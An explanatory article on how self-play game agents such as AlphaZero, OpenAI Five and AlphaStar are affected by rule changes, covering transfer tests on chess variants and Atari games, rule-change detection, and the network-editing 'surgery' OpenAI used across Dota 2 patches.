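# Retraining self-play game agents when the rules change

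## How self-play agents learn a game, and what a rule change alters

Self-play trains a program to play a game by having it play against current or past copies of itself. IBM researchers used it in 1992 for TD-Gammon, a backgammon program with a small neural network. Between 2017 and 2019, self-play produced three of the best-known game-playing agents. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, and beat a champion program in each. OpenAI Five plays Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base, and it defeated the reigning world champions in April 2019. DeepMind's AlphaStar plays StarCraft II, in which each player runs an economy and commands an army in real time. It reached Grandmaster level, above 99.8% of ranked human players.

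The publishers of Dota 2 and StarCraft II regularly release updates, called patches, that alter units, items, characters or maps. Chess has also changed, but more slowly. Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) note in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* that stalemate, now a draw, counted as a win in shatranj, an early ancestor of chess. A human player reads about a change and adjusts, but what a trained network needs depends on how it learned to play.

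### The self-play loop

AlphaZero has the loop in its plainest form. At the centre is a neural network, a function *f* with a very large number of adjustable values, its weights, written θ. For any board position *s* the network gives two outputs:

(**p**, *v*) = *f*θ(*s*)

The policy, **p**, is a list of probabilities, one for each possible move. The value estimate, *v*, is a single number that predicts how the game will end from this position, on a scale where +1 is a win, 0 a draw and −1 a loss. Before training the weights are random and both outputs are noise. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe the cycle that improves them:

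1. The program plays a game against itself. Before each move it runs a search, guided by the network, which returns its own set of move probabilities, **π**. The program draws its move from these.
2. When the game ends, the rules give a result, *z*. The program stores every position of the game together with **π** and *z*.
3. An optimiser adjusts the weights slightly, so that *v* moves towards *z* and **p** moves towards **π**.
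4. The adjusted network plays the next games, and the cycle starts again.

The adjustment reduces a quantity called the loss:

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

The squared term grows when the network predicts the wrong result. The logarithmic term shrinks as the policy puts more probability on the moves the search rated highly, and the term with *c* keeps the weights from growing too large.

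Plaat (2020), in the textbook *Learning to Play*, explains that the program can improve without a teacher because the search looks ahead and finds better moves than the policy gives on its own. The network therefore always trains on examples somewhat better than its unaided play, and a better network then makes the next search better. For chess, training took 44 million games and nine hours, with 5,000 of Google's TPU chips generating the games. All the training targets came from those games. The search that produced **π** considered only moves that were legal at the time, and the scoring that produced *z* followed the same rules.

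OpenAI Five used the same cycle with different methods. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) had the latest policy play itself in 80% of games and older versions in the other 20%. A game of Dota 2 involves some 20,000 decisions, so it is hard to judge any one of them from the final result. The team therefore added smaller rewards for events such as gathering resources or killing enemies. The update makes an action more probable if things go better after it than the value estimate predicted.

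A common remedy for forgetting is to have an agent also play against older versions of itself. *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's announcement of the agent of that name, illustrates the problem with rock-paper-scissors. An agent that trains only against its latest self may go from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock without improving. To address this, DeepMind trained AlphaStar in a league, a population of agents that included "exploiters" trained to find the main agents' weaknesses.

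AlphaStar is also a less pure case of self-play. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how it was first trained to imitate human players from 971,000 recorded games, then penalised during self-play for straying too far from the imitation. The recorded games came from versions 4.8.2 to 4.8.6 of StarCraft II, so a patch that changes which strategies work would make the human examples outdated as well as the self-play.

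### Playing with search and without it

When AlphaZero plays, it does not simply take the move its policy rates highest. It runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one simulated line at a time. At each point in the tree the search follows the move *a* with the highest score. Plaat gives the formula for AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate predecessor:

score(*a*) = *w*ₐ/*n*ₐ + *C* · *p*ₐ · √*n* / (1 + *n*ₐ)

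Here *n* is the number of visits to the position, and *n*ₐ is the number of times the search has tried *a* from it. The fraction *w*ₐ/*n*ₐ is the average result of those tries, *p*ₐ is the policy's probability for the move, and *C* is a constant. The search tends to pick moves that have done well so far, or that the policy rates as probable but the search has rarely tried. Where a simulated line stops, the search uses the value estimate instead of playing out the rest of the game.

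Self-play requires a simulator, which is code that takes a position and a move and returns the next position. Silver and colleagues state that AlphaZero has perfect knowledge of the rules in this form. Its search uses the rules to generate positions, detect the end of a game and score the result.

OpenAI Five does not use search to plan its moves. About seven times a second, its network receives some 16,000 numbers that describe the visible state of the game, and the program samples an action from the resulting policy. *AI and Wargaming* (2020) points out that AlphaStar has no search-based planning either. Vinyals and colleagues present this as an advantage, since a search is only as good as its model of the game. AlphaStar uses its value estimate only during training, so afterwards the policy alone chooses each action. The game's engine will enforce a new rule on such an agent, but the agent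 cannot test a move in the engine before making it.

### Three places where the rules are stored

The rules of a game are thus reflected in the simulator, in the shape of the network's inputs and outputs, and in the weights. The simulator is readable code, and people design the inputs and outputs to fit the rules. AlphaZero's chess network takes in a stack of 119 grids of 8×8 squares. Most of them show where each type of piece stands now and stood in the previous seven positions, and a few record details such as castling rights and the count towards the 50-move draw. The output is 73 grids of the same size, with one entry for each of 4,672 conceivable moves. The weights encode the practical consequences of the rules, such as what a bishop is worth or when a king is safe, in a form that nobody can look up and edit.

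A ban on castling shows how differently the three behave. Each player may castle at most once a game, moving the king two squares towards a rook and the rook to the king's other side. This usually takes the king out of danger.

Banning castling takes about one line of code in the simulator. The routine that lists legal moves leaves castling out, which shortens the list for any position by at most two moves.

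Removing castling doesn't change the size of the network's inputs or outputs. Four of the 119 input grids encode castling rights, and these are now zero in every position. The output has no separate category for castling, which it treats as an ordinary sliding move of the king by two squares. AlphaZero sets the probability of every illegal move to zero and rescales the rest, so the program never castles. A programmer can make the change in a few minutes, and the program then plays legal no-castling chess.

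The weights are unchanged and come from 44 million games in which both sides could castle. Under the ordinary rules, pushing the central pawns and opening lines towards a king on its starting square is often harmless, because the king can castle away two moves later. The value estimate for such positions still reflects games in which it usually did. The policy also still favours moves made mainly to clear the squares between king and rook.

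The four zeroed grids give the rest of the network some information about the rule change, since its training included plenty of positions without castling rights. But in those positions a king or a rook had already moved, very often because the king had castled. The training never included a game in which both sides lacked the rights at move one, with every piece on its starting square, so the network's estimate for that position is an extrapolation.

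The search corrects some of the errors that the rule change causes. It will not plan to castle, and it will find the right result under the new rule when a forced mate is within its reach. In an opening, however, the simulated lines stop long before the game ends, and the old weights still produce the evaluation at the end of each line. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar would lack even this partial correction after a comparable change, because they choose actions without search.

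No one can work out the correct new values from the rule alone, either. Tomašev and colleagues, who trained AlphaZero from scratch on no-castling chess and eight other variants, described two opposite guesses about how removing castling would affect play. Exposed kings might lead to more attacking play, or to less, because players normally castle before they attack and would now be open to a counterattack. Finding out which guess is right takes a great many games.

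### What different changes disturb

Whether a rule change breaks the network's inputs and outputs has little to do with how large the change looks. The last column below gives predictions based on how the agents work, not measurements.

| Change | Example | Simulator or engine | Inputs and outputs | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical balance | A StarCraft II unit costs more | New constants | Unchanged | Estimates somewhat off |
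| New items or actions | Dota 2 version 7.20 adds items and an item slot | New mechanics | New entries needed | Nothing learned about the additions |
| Starting position | Chess960 shuffles the back-rank pieces | New set-up | Largely unchanged | Openings unfamiliar, endgames mostly sound |
| Board size | Go on 9×9 instead of 19×19 | New dimensions | 82 possible moves instead of 362 | Local patterns may survive, whole-board judgement may not |
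| Winning condition | Stalemate becomes a win | New scoring | Unchanged | Values wrong wherever stalemate matters |
| Different game | Shogi instead of chess | Replaced | 362 input grids instead of 119, 11,259 moves instead of 4,672 | Little obvious to reuse |

Numerical changes are the mildest, at least for some purposes. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), a benchmark for learning StarCraft II from recorded games, pools nearly five million games from versions 4.8.2 to 4.9.2. Two balance patches fall within that span, but the paper treats the differences as small enough to ignore in training data. A Grandmaster-level agent might still do worse against a good opponent who had adapted to the patch.

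If a new winning condition makes stalemate a win, the network's input and the legal moves in each position stay the same, and only the final score changes. An agent without search would have no evidence of the change until a game ended, and AlphaZero's search would detect it only from positions where it could reach a stalemate. Yet some endgames that used to be draws are now wins, so a trade of pieces that leads to one of them, perhaps thirty moves earlier, has a different value.

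New items and actions cause a more mechanical problem. Berner and colleagues explain that such changes can alter the sizes of the network's layers and the meaning of its category inputs, so that the old weights no longer fit. OpenAI Five also had rules outside the network. Hand-written scripts decided the order in which heroes bought items, and the team made small corrections to its hand-set rewards when the game version changed. Real patches also combine changes from different rows of the table, as version 7.20 did when it altered both the map and the items.

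Silver and colleagues trained a separate AlphaZero network for each of chess, shogi and Go, using the same training algorithm, general network design and nearly all the same settings. The claim that AlphaZero mastered three games is therefore true of the training procedure, not of any single trained player. In *AlphaZero*, DeepMind's later announcement of the full results, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) concede that AI systems with a highly developed skill often fail on "even slightly modified tasks", and they offer the single algorithm as a step towards overcoming this. It is a step, but being able to train players for different games with one algorithm does not by itself make any of those players able to adapt to a modified game.

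### Ways of responding, and how to measure them

After a rule change, developers can use the existing network with no further training, which is called zero-shot transfer. They can also fine-tune it, which means continuing to train the old weights under the new rules. If the old network no longer fits the game, they have to alter it first. OpenAI uses the term "surgery" for doing this without losing skill. Developers can also train from scratch, discarding the old weights and starting from random ones.

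Fine-tuning an agent from its old weights can give a worse result than training from scratch, a problem called negative transfer. Self-play could plausibly cause it because the agent's own habits determine which games it learns from. An agent with strong habits from the old rules may seldom try the moves that work well under the new ones.

To compare these options researchers need a measure of strength, and most use ratings. A rating system gives each player a number such that the difference between two numbers predicts how often one player beats the other. In Elo, the system familiar from chess, the predicted chance follows an S-shaped curve. Silver and colleagues write it as

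P(*a* beats *b*) = 1 / (1 + exp(*c*(*e*(*b*) − *e*(*a*))))

where *e*(*a*) and *e*(*b*) are the ratings and *c* is a constant that fixes the size of a point. OpenAI used a related system, TrueSkill. In its set-up a lead of 8.3 points means that the stronger agent wins about 80% of games. An agent that acts at random has a rating of 0, a hand-written script that can beat beginners has about 105, and the version of OpenAI Five that beat the world champions has 254.

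Ratings are harder to interpret when the rules change, because agents trained on different versions of a game have to play each other on one version, which favors the agent trained on it. Berner and colleagues rated all their agents on the final version of Dota 2 that they used, and they warn that this puts the earlier agents at a disadvantage. An earlier agent's low rating reflects both weaker play and an unfamiliar patch, and the rating alone is not enough to tell how much each contributes.

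## What happens when the rules change and the agent is not retrained

If the old network still fits the changed game, the easiest option is to keep using it with its weights frozen. Only testing can show how much strength the agent keeps, and few such tests exist for the best-known self-play agents. Most of the evidence comes from related systems, mainly chess networks that learned by imitation and agents trained on single-player Atari games.

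### AlphaStar across patches and maps

AlphaStar came close to providing such a test by accident. It first learned by imitating human games played on versions of StarCraft II up to 4.8.6, but Vinyals and colleagues measured its rating under balance patch 4.9.3, in games against people on Battle.net, the official online service. It earned a Grandmaster rating with each of the game's three races, so its skill seems to have survived the rule change.

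Whether it did depends on which version AlphaStar played during its 44 days of reinforcement learning, which the paper does not state. *AlphaStar Unplugged* lists only the versions of its own replay data. If DeepMind ran the league on 4.9.3 or a version close to it, self-play had already adjusted the weights to the new balance, and the agent faced almost no further rule change.

The team also rated an earlier snapshot of AlphaStar, taken after imitation and before any reinforcement learning. This snapshot gives clearer evidence because it had learned only from the older games, so it was certainly tested on a version it had not trained on. Under 4.9.3 it averaged 3,699 points on StarCraft's rating scale, above 84% of human players, while the final agent scored between 5,835 and 6,275 depending on the race. Weights learned under the old balance were still good enough to beat most people. But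 nobody rated the same snapshot against people under the old version, so the published figures don't show whether the patch lowered its rating, or by how much.

Blizzard, the game's publisher, also updated the pool of maps for ranked games a few weeks before the test. AlphaStar already played four of the seven maps in the new pool: Cyber Forest, Kairos Junction, King's Cove and New Repugnancy. Vinyals and colleagues write in a footnote that they "simply played on the four common maps" instead of retraining. This gave AlphaStar no special privilege, because human players may also limit themselves to four maps.

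AlphaStar would have produced actions on the other three maps as well, because its network receives the terrain as part of its input, including the height of each location and whether units can walk or build there. The footnote does not show whether those actions would have been good or poor. The team chose to avoid the new maps rather than test the frozen agent on them or train it further, so the Grandmaster rating applies only to familiar maps.

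### Agents trained on an outdated copy of the game

The same mismatch arises when the game is current but the training simulator is old. *Reinforcement Learning for the Game of Balatro* (P, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes this for a single-player card game in which the player scores poker hands and buys "jokers" that modify the scoring. Training in the real game is slow, so hobbyists have written faster simulators in Python. Many of these copy versions of the game from before patches changed the core scoring, the rarity of jokers and the way difficulty rises. Strategies that an agent learned in the simulator then fail in the live game, a problem the paper calls "version drift".

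The term is useful, but the paper uses it to justify building a new simulator and does not measure what the term describes. P and colleagues wrote their simulator in Rust and used software to compare its state with the live game's at each step, but they did not run their own agent in the live game. The closest the paper comes to a measurement is a result from a community project, whose author reports that its agent won about 30% of simulated runs and 25% of real ones. That project's simulator also left out parts of the game, so missing content could explain the difference as easily as old rules could.

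### A chess network outside ordinary chess

A controlled test needs one agent with fixed weights to play both the old game and the changed one. *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) reports such a test on a 270-million-weight transformer, the type of network behind today's language models.

This network learned by imitating Stockfish, the strongest conventional chess engine, rather than by self-play. It was trained to reproduce the moves Stockfish picked as best in some 525 million positions from games on the website Lichess. It reads a position as a line of text and returns a probability for each of 1,968 conceivable moves, and the program plays the most probable one without searching. Unlike AlphaZero, the program does not filter out illegal moves first. Like the self-play agents, though, the transformer was trained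 very heavily on a single version of a game.

The researchers tested the transformer on two variants. Chess960 shuffles the back rank but keeps the aim of the game. Horde changes much more. White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all the pawns, while White still has to checkmate Black. For each form of chess, the researchers held a tournament between the transformer and five weakened versions of Stockfish, with 100 games per pairing. For Horde, they used versions of Fairy-Stockfish, an engine adapted to chess variants. They also let the transformer play on Lichess against whoever accepted a game.

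| | Standard chess | Chess960 | Horde |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal moves | 99.92% | 99.36% | 95.96% |
| Tournament place, of six | 3rd | 5th | 6th |
| Share of tournament points | 61% | 36% | 15% |
| Lichess rating | 1550 | 1571 | 1178 |

The first row holds up far better than the next two. Even so, if errors were independent, a player whose moves are legal 99.36% of the time would attempt at least one illegal move in roughly 23% of 40-move games. At the Horde rate, that would happen in about 81% of games. AlphaZero cannot make this kind of mistake, so a rule change affects only how well agents of its design play.

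### Legal moves and good moves

Mészáros and colleagues also tested single moves in positions unlike any in the training data, which separates the legality of moves from their quality more sharply than whole games do. They had removed from the data every position with more pieces of a kind than a player starts with, such as three white queens. Their most extreme test used boards with two to four white rooks and up to fifteen white knights. The transformer's move was legal on 90.2% of these boards but matched Stockfish's first choice on 2.0%, compared with 56.3% for ordinary test positions.

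A plausible reason for the gap is that a move's legality usually depends on only a small part of the board. A knight moves the same way no matter how many other knights there are, so a network that has learned the pattern can apply it almost anywhere. The network's errors fit this explanation. In a set of 1,000 chess puzzles with unusual material, its only illegal moves were four attempts to move a pinned piece (one that shields its own king from attack). To see that such a move is illegal, a player has to consider the pinned piece, the king and the attacker together. Whether a move is good depends on even more, often the whole board and both sides' plans.

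In Chess960, an agent's old judgement can lead it to play legal moves that don't suit the position. Mészáros and colleagues gave the transformer the 959 starting positions other than the standard one. In 695 of them, it moved the c-pawn or d-pawn forward two squares, a standard way to begin an ordinary game. Stockfish chose one of those two moves in only 267 positions and varied its first move much more. Most starting positions allow several decent moves, so disagreeing with Stockfish this early is not always a mistake. But the transformer's choices depended less on the arrangement of the pieces, which Chess960 is designed to make matter.

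The transformer had no information that Black wins Horde by capturing all of White's pieces, but capturing undefended pieces is usually good in ordinary chess too, so its old habit sometimes suited the new objective. It won 45 of its 250 games as Black and 31 of 250 as White. (The paper's text gives 76 wins for Black alone, but its results table and the 15% overall score both fit 76 wins in total.) This difference is weak evidence that the transformer adapted to the new objective, because it is small and Black has a slight advantage in Horde anyway.

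### Why the two measures disagree on Chess960

In the tournament, the transformer's Chess960 rating was 224 to 253 points lower than its standard chess rating, measured against each of the same five opponents in turn. On Lichess, the same frozen network's rating was 21 points higher in Chess960, which is well within the margin of error.

The opponents explain most of this. The tournament used the same opponents for both games, and Stockfish searches for the best move in Chess960 just as it does in standard chess. A Lichess rating measures a player's strength relative to the people and programs that play the same variant on the site. Humans made up 14% of the transformer's opponents in standard chess and 57% in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human players also rely on memorised openings and familiar patterns. If so, shuffling the pieces weakened both the transformer and its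 human opponents, so its rating relative to them would change little.

There are other reasons to put little weight on the Lichess figure. It is based on 100 games, and the opponents in Chess960 had an average rating of 2041, compared with 1572 in standard chess. On the usual Elo curve, a player rated 1571 should score about 6% against an opponent rated 2041, but the transformer scored 30%. The most likely explanation is that the opponents' ratings varied widely, with some opponents very strong and others weak enough to beat. The transformer's rating was also slightly higher in Chess960 than in standard chess, even though it ranked above a smaller share of players (42.9%, compared with 48.5%).

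The tournament is therefore the better guide to how much skill the network lost. Its result is more striking because the transformer never had to handle the shuffled opening itself. To vary the games, the researchers had full-strength Stockfish play the first ten moves for both sides in Chess960, so the transformer's weaker results came from the positions that followed.

A smaller network shows an even larger drop. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), whose training method Mészáros and colleagues reproduced, includes a Chess960 test of a transformer with 9 million weights. Its Lichess rating was 2054 in ordinary blitz chess and 1539 in Chess960 against other programs. These ratings also come from different pools, so the 515-point difference does not measure lost skill exactly. It fits the idea that the choice of opponents matters, since programs that search have no memorised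 openings to lose.

### Atari games with altered settings

Agents that learned Atari games by trial and error show similar losses, which suggests that the transformer's losses are not only due to learning by imitation. Unlike the transformer, these agents saw the consequences of their own moves. But the Atari games are single-player, and the agents learned from their scores without playing against copies of themselves, so the results bear on self-play only indirectly.

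Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering*, used variants that the original designers had put on the game cartridges. Space Invaders, Breakout and Freeway have 72 versions in total. Some versions of Space Invaders have invisible aliens or faster bombs, and some versions of Freeway have denser traffic. The team trained agents on the default version of each game for 200 million steps, then ran them on all the others without further training. They reported each score as a percentage of the score of an agent trained for just as long on that variant.

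In most cases the unchanged agents scored lower than these specialists, but still well above zero. The size of the loss was hard to guess from how the change looked. In Space Invaders, widening the player's cannon, which makes it easier to hit, had the greatest effect, while zigzagging bombs had no statistically significant effect. Changes also interacted, so the loss from a combination was not simply the sum of the separate losses. Testing the changes in a patch one at a time could therefore poorly predict the whole patch's effect.

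However, the default agent sometimes beat the specialists in "Timed Breakout", where the player must clear a wall of bricks as fast as possible. The ball behaves exactly as in the ordinary game, and the screen shows the time in place of the score. Rusu and colleagues were surprised by how poorly the specialists did on these versions, so a result above 100% may be due as much to the specialists' weak play as to successful transfer.

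A lower score on these variants doesn't necessarily mean that the agent learned something brittle, because the designers mostly meant the variants to be harder. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, avoided this problem by making games easier. For example, they edited the memory of the running game to stop the cars in Freeway or remove the enemies from a game about a kangaroo. Every type of agent they tested lost performance across some 30 variations of 17 games. The most robust of the standard deep-learning agents, trained with the IMPALA algorithm, lost more than half of its performance on 10 of 15 selected games, although its average score on the variations stayed above expert human level.

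In Pong, a trained agent can fail when the game becomes easier. The opponent is a simple program whose paddle follows the ball, so agents learn to use the height of that paddle as a guide to the height of the ball. If the opponent's paddle stops moving after it returns the ball, agents lose this guide, although the ball is as visible as before. Training never penalised the shortcut because the paddle and ball always moved together. Self-play could produce similar shortcuts, since an agent's opponents are copies with habits like its own, but the Atari experiments cannot confirm that.

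Blüml and colleagues also had about 130 people play 15 of the games. Each person practised for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and a variation for another 15. Scores rose on 13 of the 15 variations. The contrast with the agents is real, but harder to interpret than the paper's title implies. The researchers picked variations on which most agents did badly and on which they expected people to do well. People also had at most half an hour of practice before the variation and could keep learning while they played it, whereas the agents' weights were frozen. The experiment therefore shows that people adapt within minutes, but not how well they would do without further learning.

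### What search can repair

None of the agents described so far looked ahead in the changed game before acting. A program that searches can do so as soon as its simulator has the new rules. Suppose stalemate becomes a win for the player who inflicts it, and a stalemating move is available. The old policy gives this move a probability of 1% and gives 90% to another move, whose average value in the search is +0.1.

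AlphaZero's search formula eventually tries even improbable moves. If the constant *C* is 1.5, an untried move's average counts as 0, and all other moves are ignored, the search first tries the stalemate after about 180 simulations. The simulator scores it as a win (+1), and most later simulations go to that move, so the outdated policy only wastes some computing time.

The repair has limits. If the old policy assigns the right move a probability of 0.01%, the same calculation gives about 460,000 simulations. A stalemate fifteen moves away may also lie beyond the end of the simulated lines, where the old value estimate still scores stalemate as a draw.

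Search also needs the right goal. Ordinary Stockfish could not play in the Horde tournament because its search aims at checkmate, and White has no king in Horde. More computing time would not have helped, so Mészáros and colleagues had to use an engine with the variant's rules built in.

Rule changes are harder to handle for programs that search with a learned model of the game instead of a simulator. *AlphaStar Unplugged* includes a StarCraft agent of this kind, which reached an Elo rating of 1578 with search at play time and 1425 without it, using the same weights. The rules did not change in those games. After a patch, the learned model would still predict the consequences of actions under the old rules, so the search would plan for the old game until someone retrained the model.

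### Detecting that the rules have changed

Developers can update a simulator only if they know the rules have changed. *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games* (Peng, Balloch and Riedl, 2021) considers an agent that isn't told about the change, like a visitor who joins a family's Monopoly game and discovers that they play by house rules.

Their program keeps an explicit record of the game, separate from the network's weights. It contains fixed facts, such as the price of each property, and rules that give the result of an action in a given situation. After every step the program compares what happened with the record and treats any mismatch as a rule change. For rules that involve chance, such as the number of sides on a die, the program needs repeated observations to establish with confidence that the distribution of results has shifted.

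An independent team at the University of Southern California prepared altered versions of Monopoly and kept the alterations secret. The program detected 73.8% of them and raised no false alarms. When it detected a change, it did so in a single step. The paper's average of 5.86 steps is higher because it includes games in which the program missed the change. Some of the missed changes did not affect how often the agent won.

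In a separate experiment, Peng and colleagues set the price of some properties to $1,499, or their rent to nothing. Their trained agents' win rate against a hand-written opponent fell from about 48% to about 25%. It returned to around 50% after the agents trained on the altered game, and an agent that took the record of facts as an extra input recovered faster than one without it. The longer-term plan was for an agent to retrain between moves by playing imaginary games under its updated record of the rules. The paper tests only parts of that plan. The retraining used the real game, and predictions of the next position from the learned rules still contained errors.

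Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, applied the idea in small grid worlds with a system called WorldCloner, which detects a change, relearns the affected rules and retrains its policy on imagined experience. The results depended on the kind of change. When a door that had opened with a yellow key needed a blue one instead, a rival system, Dreamer, which also trains on imagined experience, adapted sooner than WorldCloner. When deadly lava became safe to walk on and opened a shortcut to the goal, WorldCloner adapted but Dreamer never found the shortcut. A rule change that makes an old strategy fail soon affects an agent's results, but a change that only adds a better option may not. The old route still works, and an agent that has learned to avoid lava is unlikely to discover that it is now harmless.

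## Editing OpenAI Five's network to continue training across Dota 2 patches

An agent with frozen weights cannot adjust to new rules, so the natural next step is to keep training it under them. This is simple while the old network still fits the game, but OpenAI Five's often stopped fitting. Valve, the publisher of Dota 2, released patches that added items and abilities the network had no inputs or outputs for. OpenAI's developers also redesigned parts of the network, more often than Valve changed the game. They still trained a single set of weights from June 2018 to April 2019, editing the network at each change.

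Berner and colleagues give three reasons for the changes. First, the team kept finding better ways to train the agent, such as using a larger network or a fuller description of the game. Second, it had started with a simplified form of Dota 2 and gradually added the missing parts, as ordinary engineering practice rather than an attempt to design an ideal curriculum. Third, Valve released patches, and the agent had to play the current version to face human players.

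The usual response to such changes was to train from scratch. In August 2018, OpenAI (2018) described this as its normal practice for a major revision. Starting over is safe, whereas choosing by hand which old weights to keep is difficult and makes an experiment hard to repeat. But OpenAI Five changed about every two weeks, and training it to a high level took months. The team therefore developed surgery tools, which edit the old network offline so that training can resume without a loss of skill.

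### Making the new network act like the old one

In the simplest case only the network's design changes, while the game, the observations and the actions stay the same. Here the team required the new policy, π′, to give the same action probabilities as the old policy, π, for every observation *o*:

π′(*o*) = π(*o*) for every *o*

This condition only requires the outputs to match, so the new network can have more weights, in a different arrangement.

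When the team added an observation, the two networks no longer took the same input, so the equation could not apply. The solution was to compare them one step earlier. A program called the encoder, *E*, reads the state of the game, *s*, and turns it into the list of numbers that the network receives. A new observation changes the encoder to *E*′, but the game is still in the same state. The condition becomes:

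π′(*E*′(*s*)) = π(*E*(*s*)) for every *s*

At any moment of a game, the new network must therefore assign each action the same probability as the old one does, even though it receives more information.

A network that meets this condition starts with all of the old agent's skill. The new weights need to have no effect at first, but training must be able to change them so that they can improve the agent later.

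### Adding units to a layer

A network layer consists of units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result on. Suppose one layer turns an input **x** into **y**, and the next turns **y** into **z**:

**y** = *W*₁**x** + **b**₁

**z** = *W*₂**y** + **b**₂

Adding units to the first layer makes **y** longer. *W*₁ and **b**₁ need extra rows to compute the new entries, and *W*₂ needs extra columns to take them as input. OpenAI filled the extra rows with random numbers and the extra columns with zeros. The next layer multiplies the new units' outputs by zero, so **z** doesn't change.

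A small example shows why this works. An old network receives the inputs (1, 2) and gives an output of 3. A programmer adds one linear unit with incoming weights of 0.3 and −0.2 and an outgoing weight of 0. The unit's activation, the number it passes on, is

0.3 × 1 + (−0.2) × 2 = −0.1

and the output is still 3 + 0 × (−0.1) = 3.

Now suppose the correct output was 4, and training minimises half the squared error. The gradient, which determines the direction and size of the correction, is 3 − 4 = −1 at the output. For the outgoing weight, it is −1 times the unit's activation, or −1 × −0.1 = 0.1. With a step size of 0.1, the weight moves from 0 to −0.01. The unit now adds −0.01 × −0.1 = 0.001 to the output, which brings it slightly closer to 4, leaving aside the corrections to the old weights. The incoming weights do not change in the first step because their gradient is multiplied by the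 outgoing weight, which was 0. They can change from the second step on.

Other starting values would fail in one way or the other:

| Incoming weights | Outgoing weight | First output | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and −0.2 | 0 | 3 | The unit starts to learn |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 3 | Every gradient for the unit is 0, so it never learns |
| 0.3 and −0.2 | 0.5 | 2.95 | The unit learns, but the output has changed |

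Even an error of 0.05 can matter, because a real edit may add thousands of units whose errors spread through the rest of the network. Berner and colleagues warn that this noise makes the agent play badly. The bad play then causes large gradients, which destroy behaviour the agent had already learned.

### The origin of the method

OpenAI adapted its editing method from work on image recognition. In *Net2Net*, Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens (2015) proposed edits that enlarge a trained network without changing the function it computes, so that researchers would not have to train every new design from random weights.

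Chen and colleagues widen a layer differently from OpenAI. They copy an existing unit and divide its outgoing weights by the number of copies, including the original. If a unit outputs 3 and has an outgoing weight of 1, two copies with outgoing weights of 0.5 contribute the same total. However, identical copies receive identical gradients, so they would stay identical throughout training. Chen and colleagues therefore add a little noise to the copies, unless the training method already has a random element that separates them. With this noise, the new network matches the old one only approximately. OpenAI's new units differ from the start because their incoming weights are random, and their outgoing weights of zero keep the match exact.

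*Net2Net* also describes how to add layers to a network. Each new layer starts as an identity, passing on its input unchanged, and training can later make it more useful. This works only with certain types of unit.

To test widening, Chen and colleagues began with a narrow network that had about 30% of the usual weights in most layers. After they widened it to the standard size, it needed about three million batches of images to reach its final accuracy. A network of the same size that started with random weights needed roughly two million more to match that accuracy. The widened network also learned faster than one whose extra units had random incoming and outgoing weights. Chen and colleagues advise starting the larger network with about a tenth of the usual learning rate, which controls the size of each correction, because its training continues that of the smaller network.

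Cascade-correlation, a method from 1990, also enlarged a trained network, but it froze the existing units when it added new ones. The network performed worse until the new units had adapted, and the old and new parts could not adjust to each other. A function-preserving edit avoids the initial drop, so all the weights can keep training.

In the image experiments, the network grew but the task stayed the same. OpenAI had to apply the method while the game and the network's inputs and outputs were changing.

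### New observations and actions

New observations were the most common reason for surgery. They need extra weights between the new inputs and the first layer that receives them, and OpenAI set these weights to zero. For example, in October 2018 the team added timers for the next appearance of neutral creeps (computer-controlled monsters) and of runes, which give a hero a temporary bonus. Immediately after the change, the agent played as if the timers were absent. But if a timer read 5 and the gradient at the unit it fed was −1, the gradient for the new weight would be −5, so the agent could start learning to use the timer at once. Starting from zero is safe here because the units that receive the timer already have different weights and receive different gradients.

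The team also used surgery to separate actions that had shared an output. Dota 2 players place wards, items that reveal part of the map. In an early version of OpenAI Five, one part of the network determined both where a hero walked and where it placed wards. OpenAI noticed that the agent often dropped wards in the direction it seemed to be walking, and suspected that this part of the network had specialised in movement. The developers replaced it with two identical copies, one for each purpose. Both initially produced the same outputs as the original, but each then learned from its own kind of action, so they could diverge during training.

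### Doubling the network's memory

The hardest change to the network's design was enlarging its LSTM (long short-term memory), a layer that carries information from one moment of the game to the next. On 26 August 2018 the team increased it from 2,048 to 4,096 units. The network grew from 43.8 million weights to 156.7 million, because every unit in the layer connects to every other, so doubling the units roughly quadruples the layer's connections.

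In an ordinary layer, new units have separate incoming and outgoing weights, so OpenAI could make the incoming weights random and set the outgoing ones to zero. An LSTM feeds its output back into itself at each step, so the team saw no way to separate the two sets. Random weights of normal size would have disturbed the old units, while all-zero weights would have left the new units identical, with identical gradients, so that training could never make them differ.

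As a compromise, the developers used very small random numbers. They tried different sizes and chose the largest that did not noticeably lower the agent's TrueSkill rating. This edit therefore met the condition of equal behaviour only approximately, and they had to check it by playing games.

In a textbook LSTM, using random weights into the new units and zero weights from them to the old units and later layers would seem to avoid the problem. The old units would then behave exactly as before. Berner and colleagues do not discuss this option, and other details of their network may have ruled it out.

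### Why removing parts was harder

Deleting part of a network without changing its behaviour is harder than adding a part, because an existing part usually has an effect. If a network adds its two inputs and a programmer deletes the second, no weight on the first can give the same sum for every pair of inputs. Requiring the edited network to behave the same as the original therefore rules out most deletions. When an observation became obsolete, the team often left it in the network and set it to a constant.

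A programmer can delete a constant input without changing the network's output by adding its contribution to the bias (the constant term, **b** in the equations above). For example, if an input is always 2 and its weight is 1, the programmer can remove it and add 2 to the bias. The team may have removed some obsolete observations this way in October and November 2018, when the number of weights fell, but Berner and colleagues do not describe the method.

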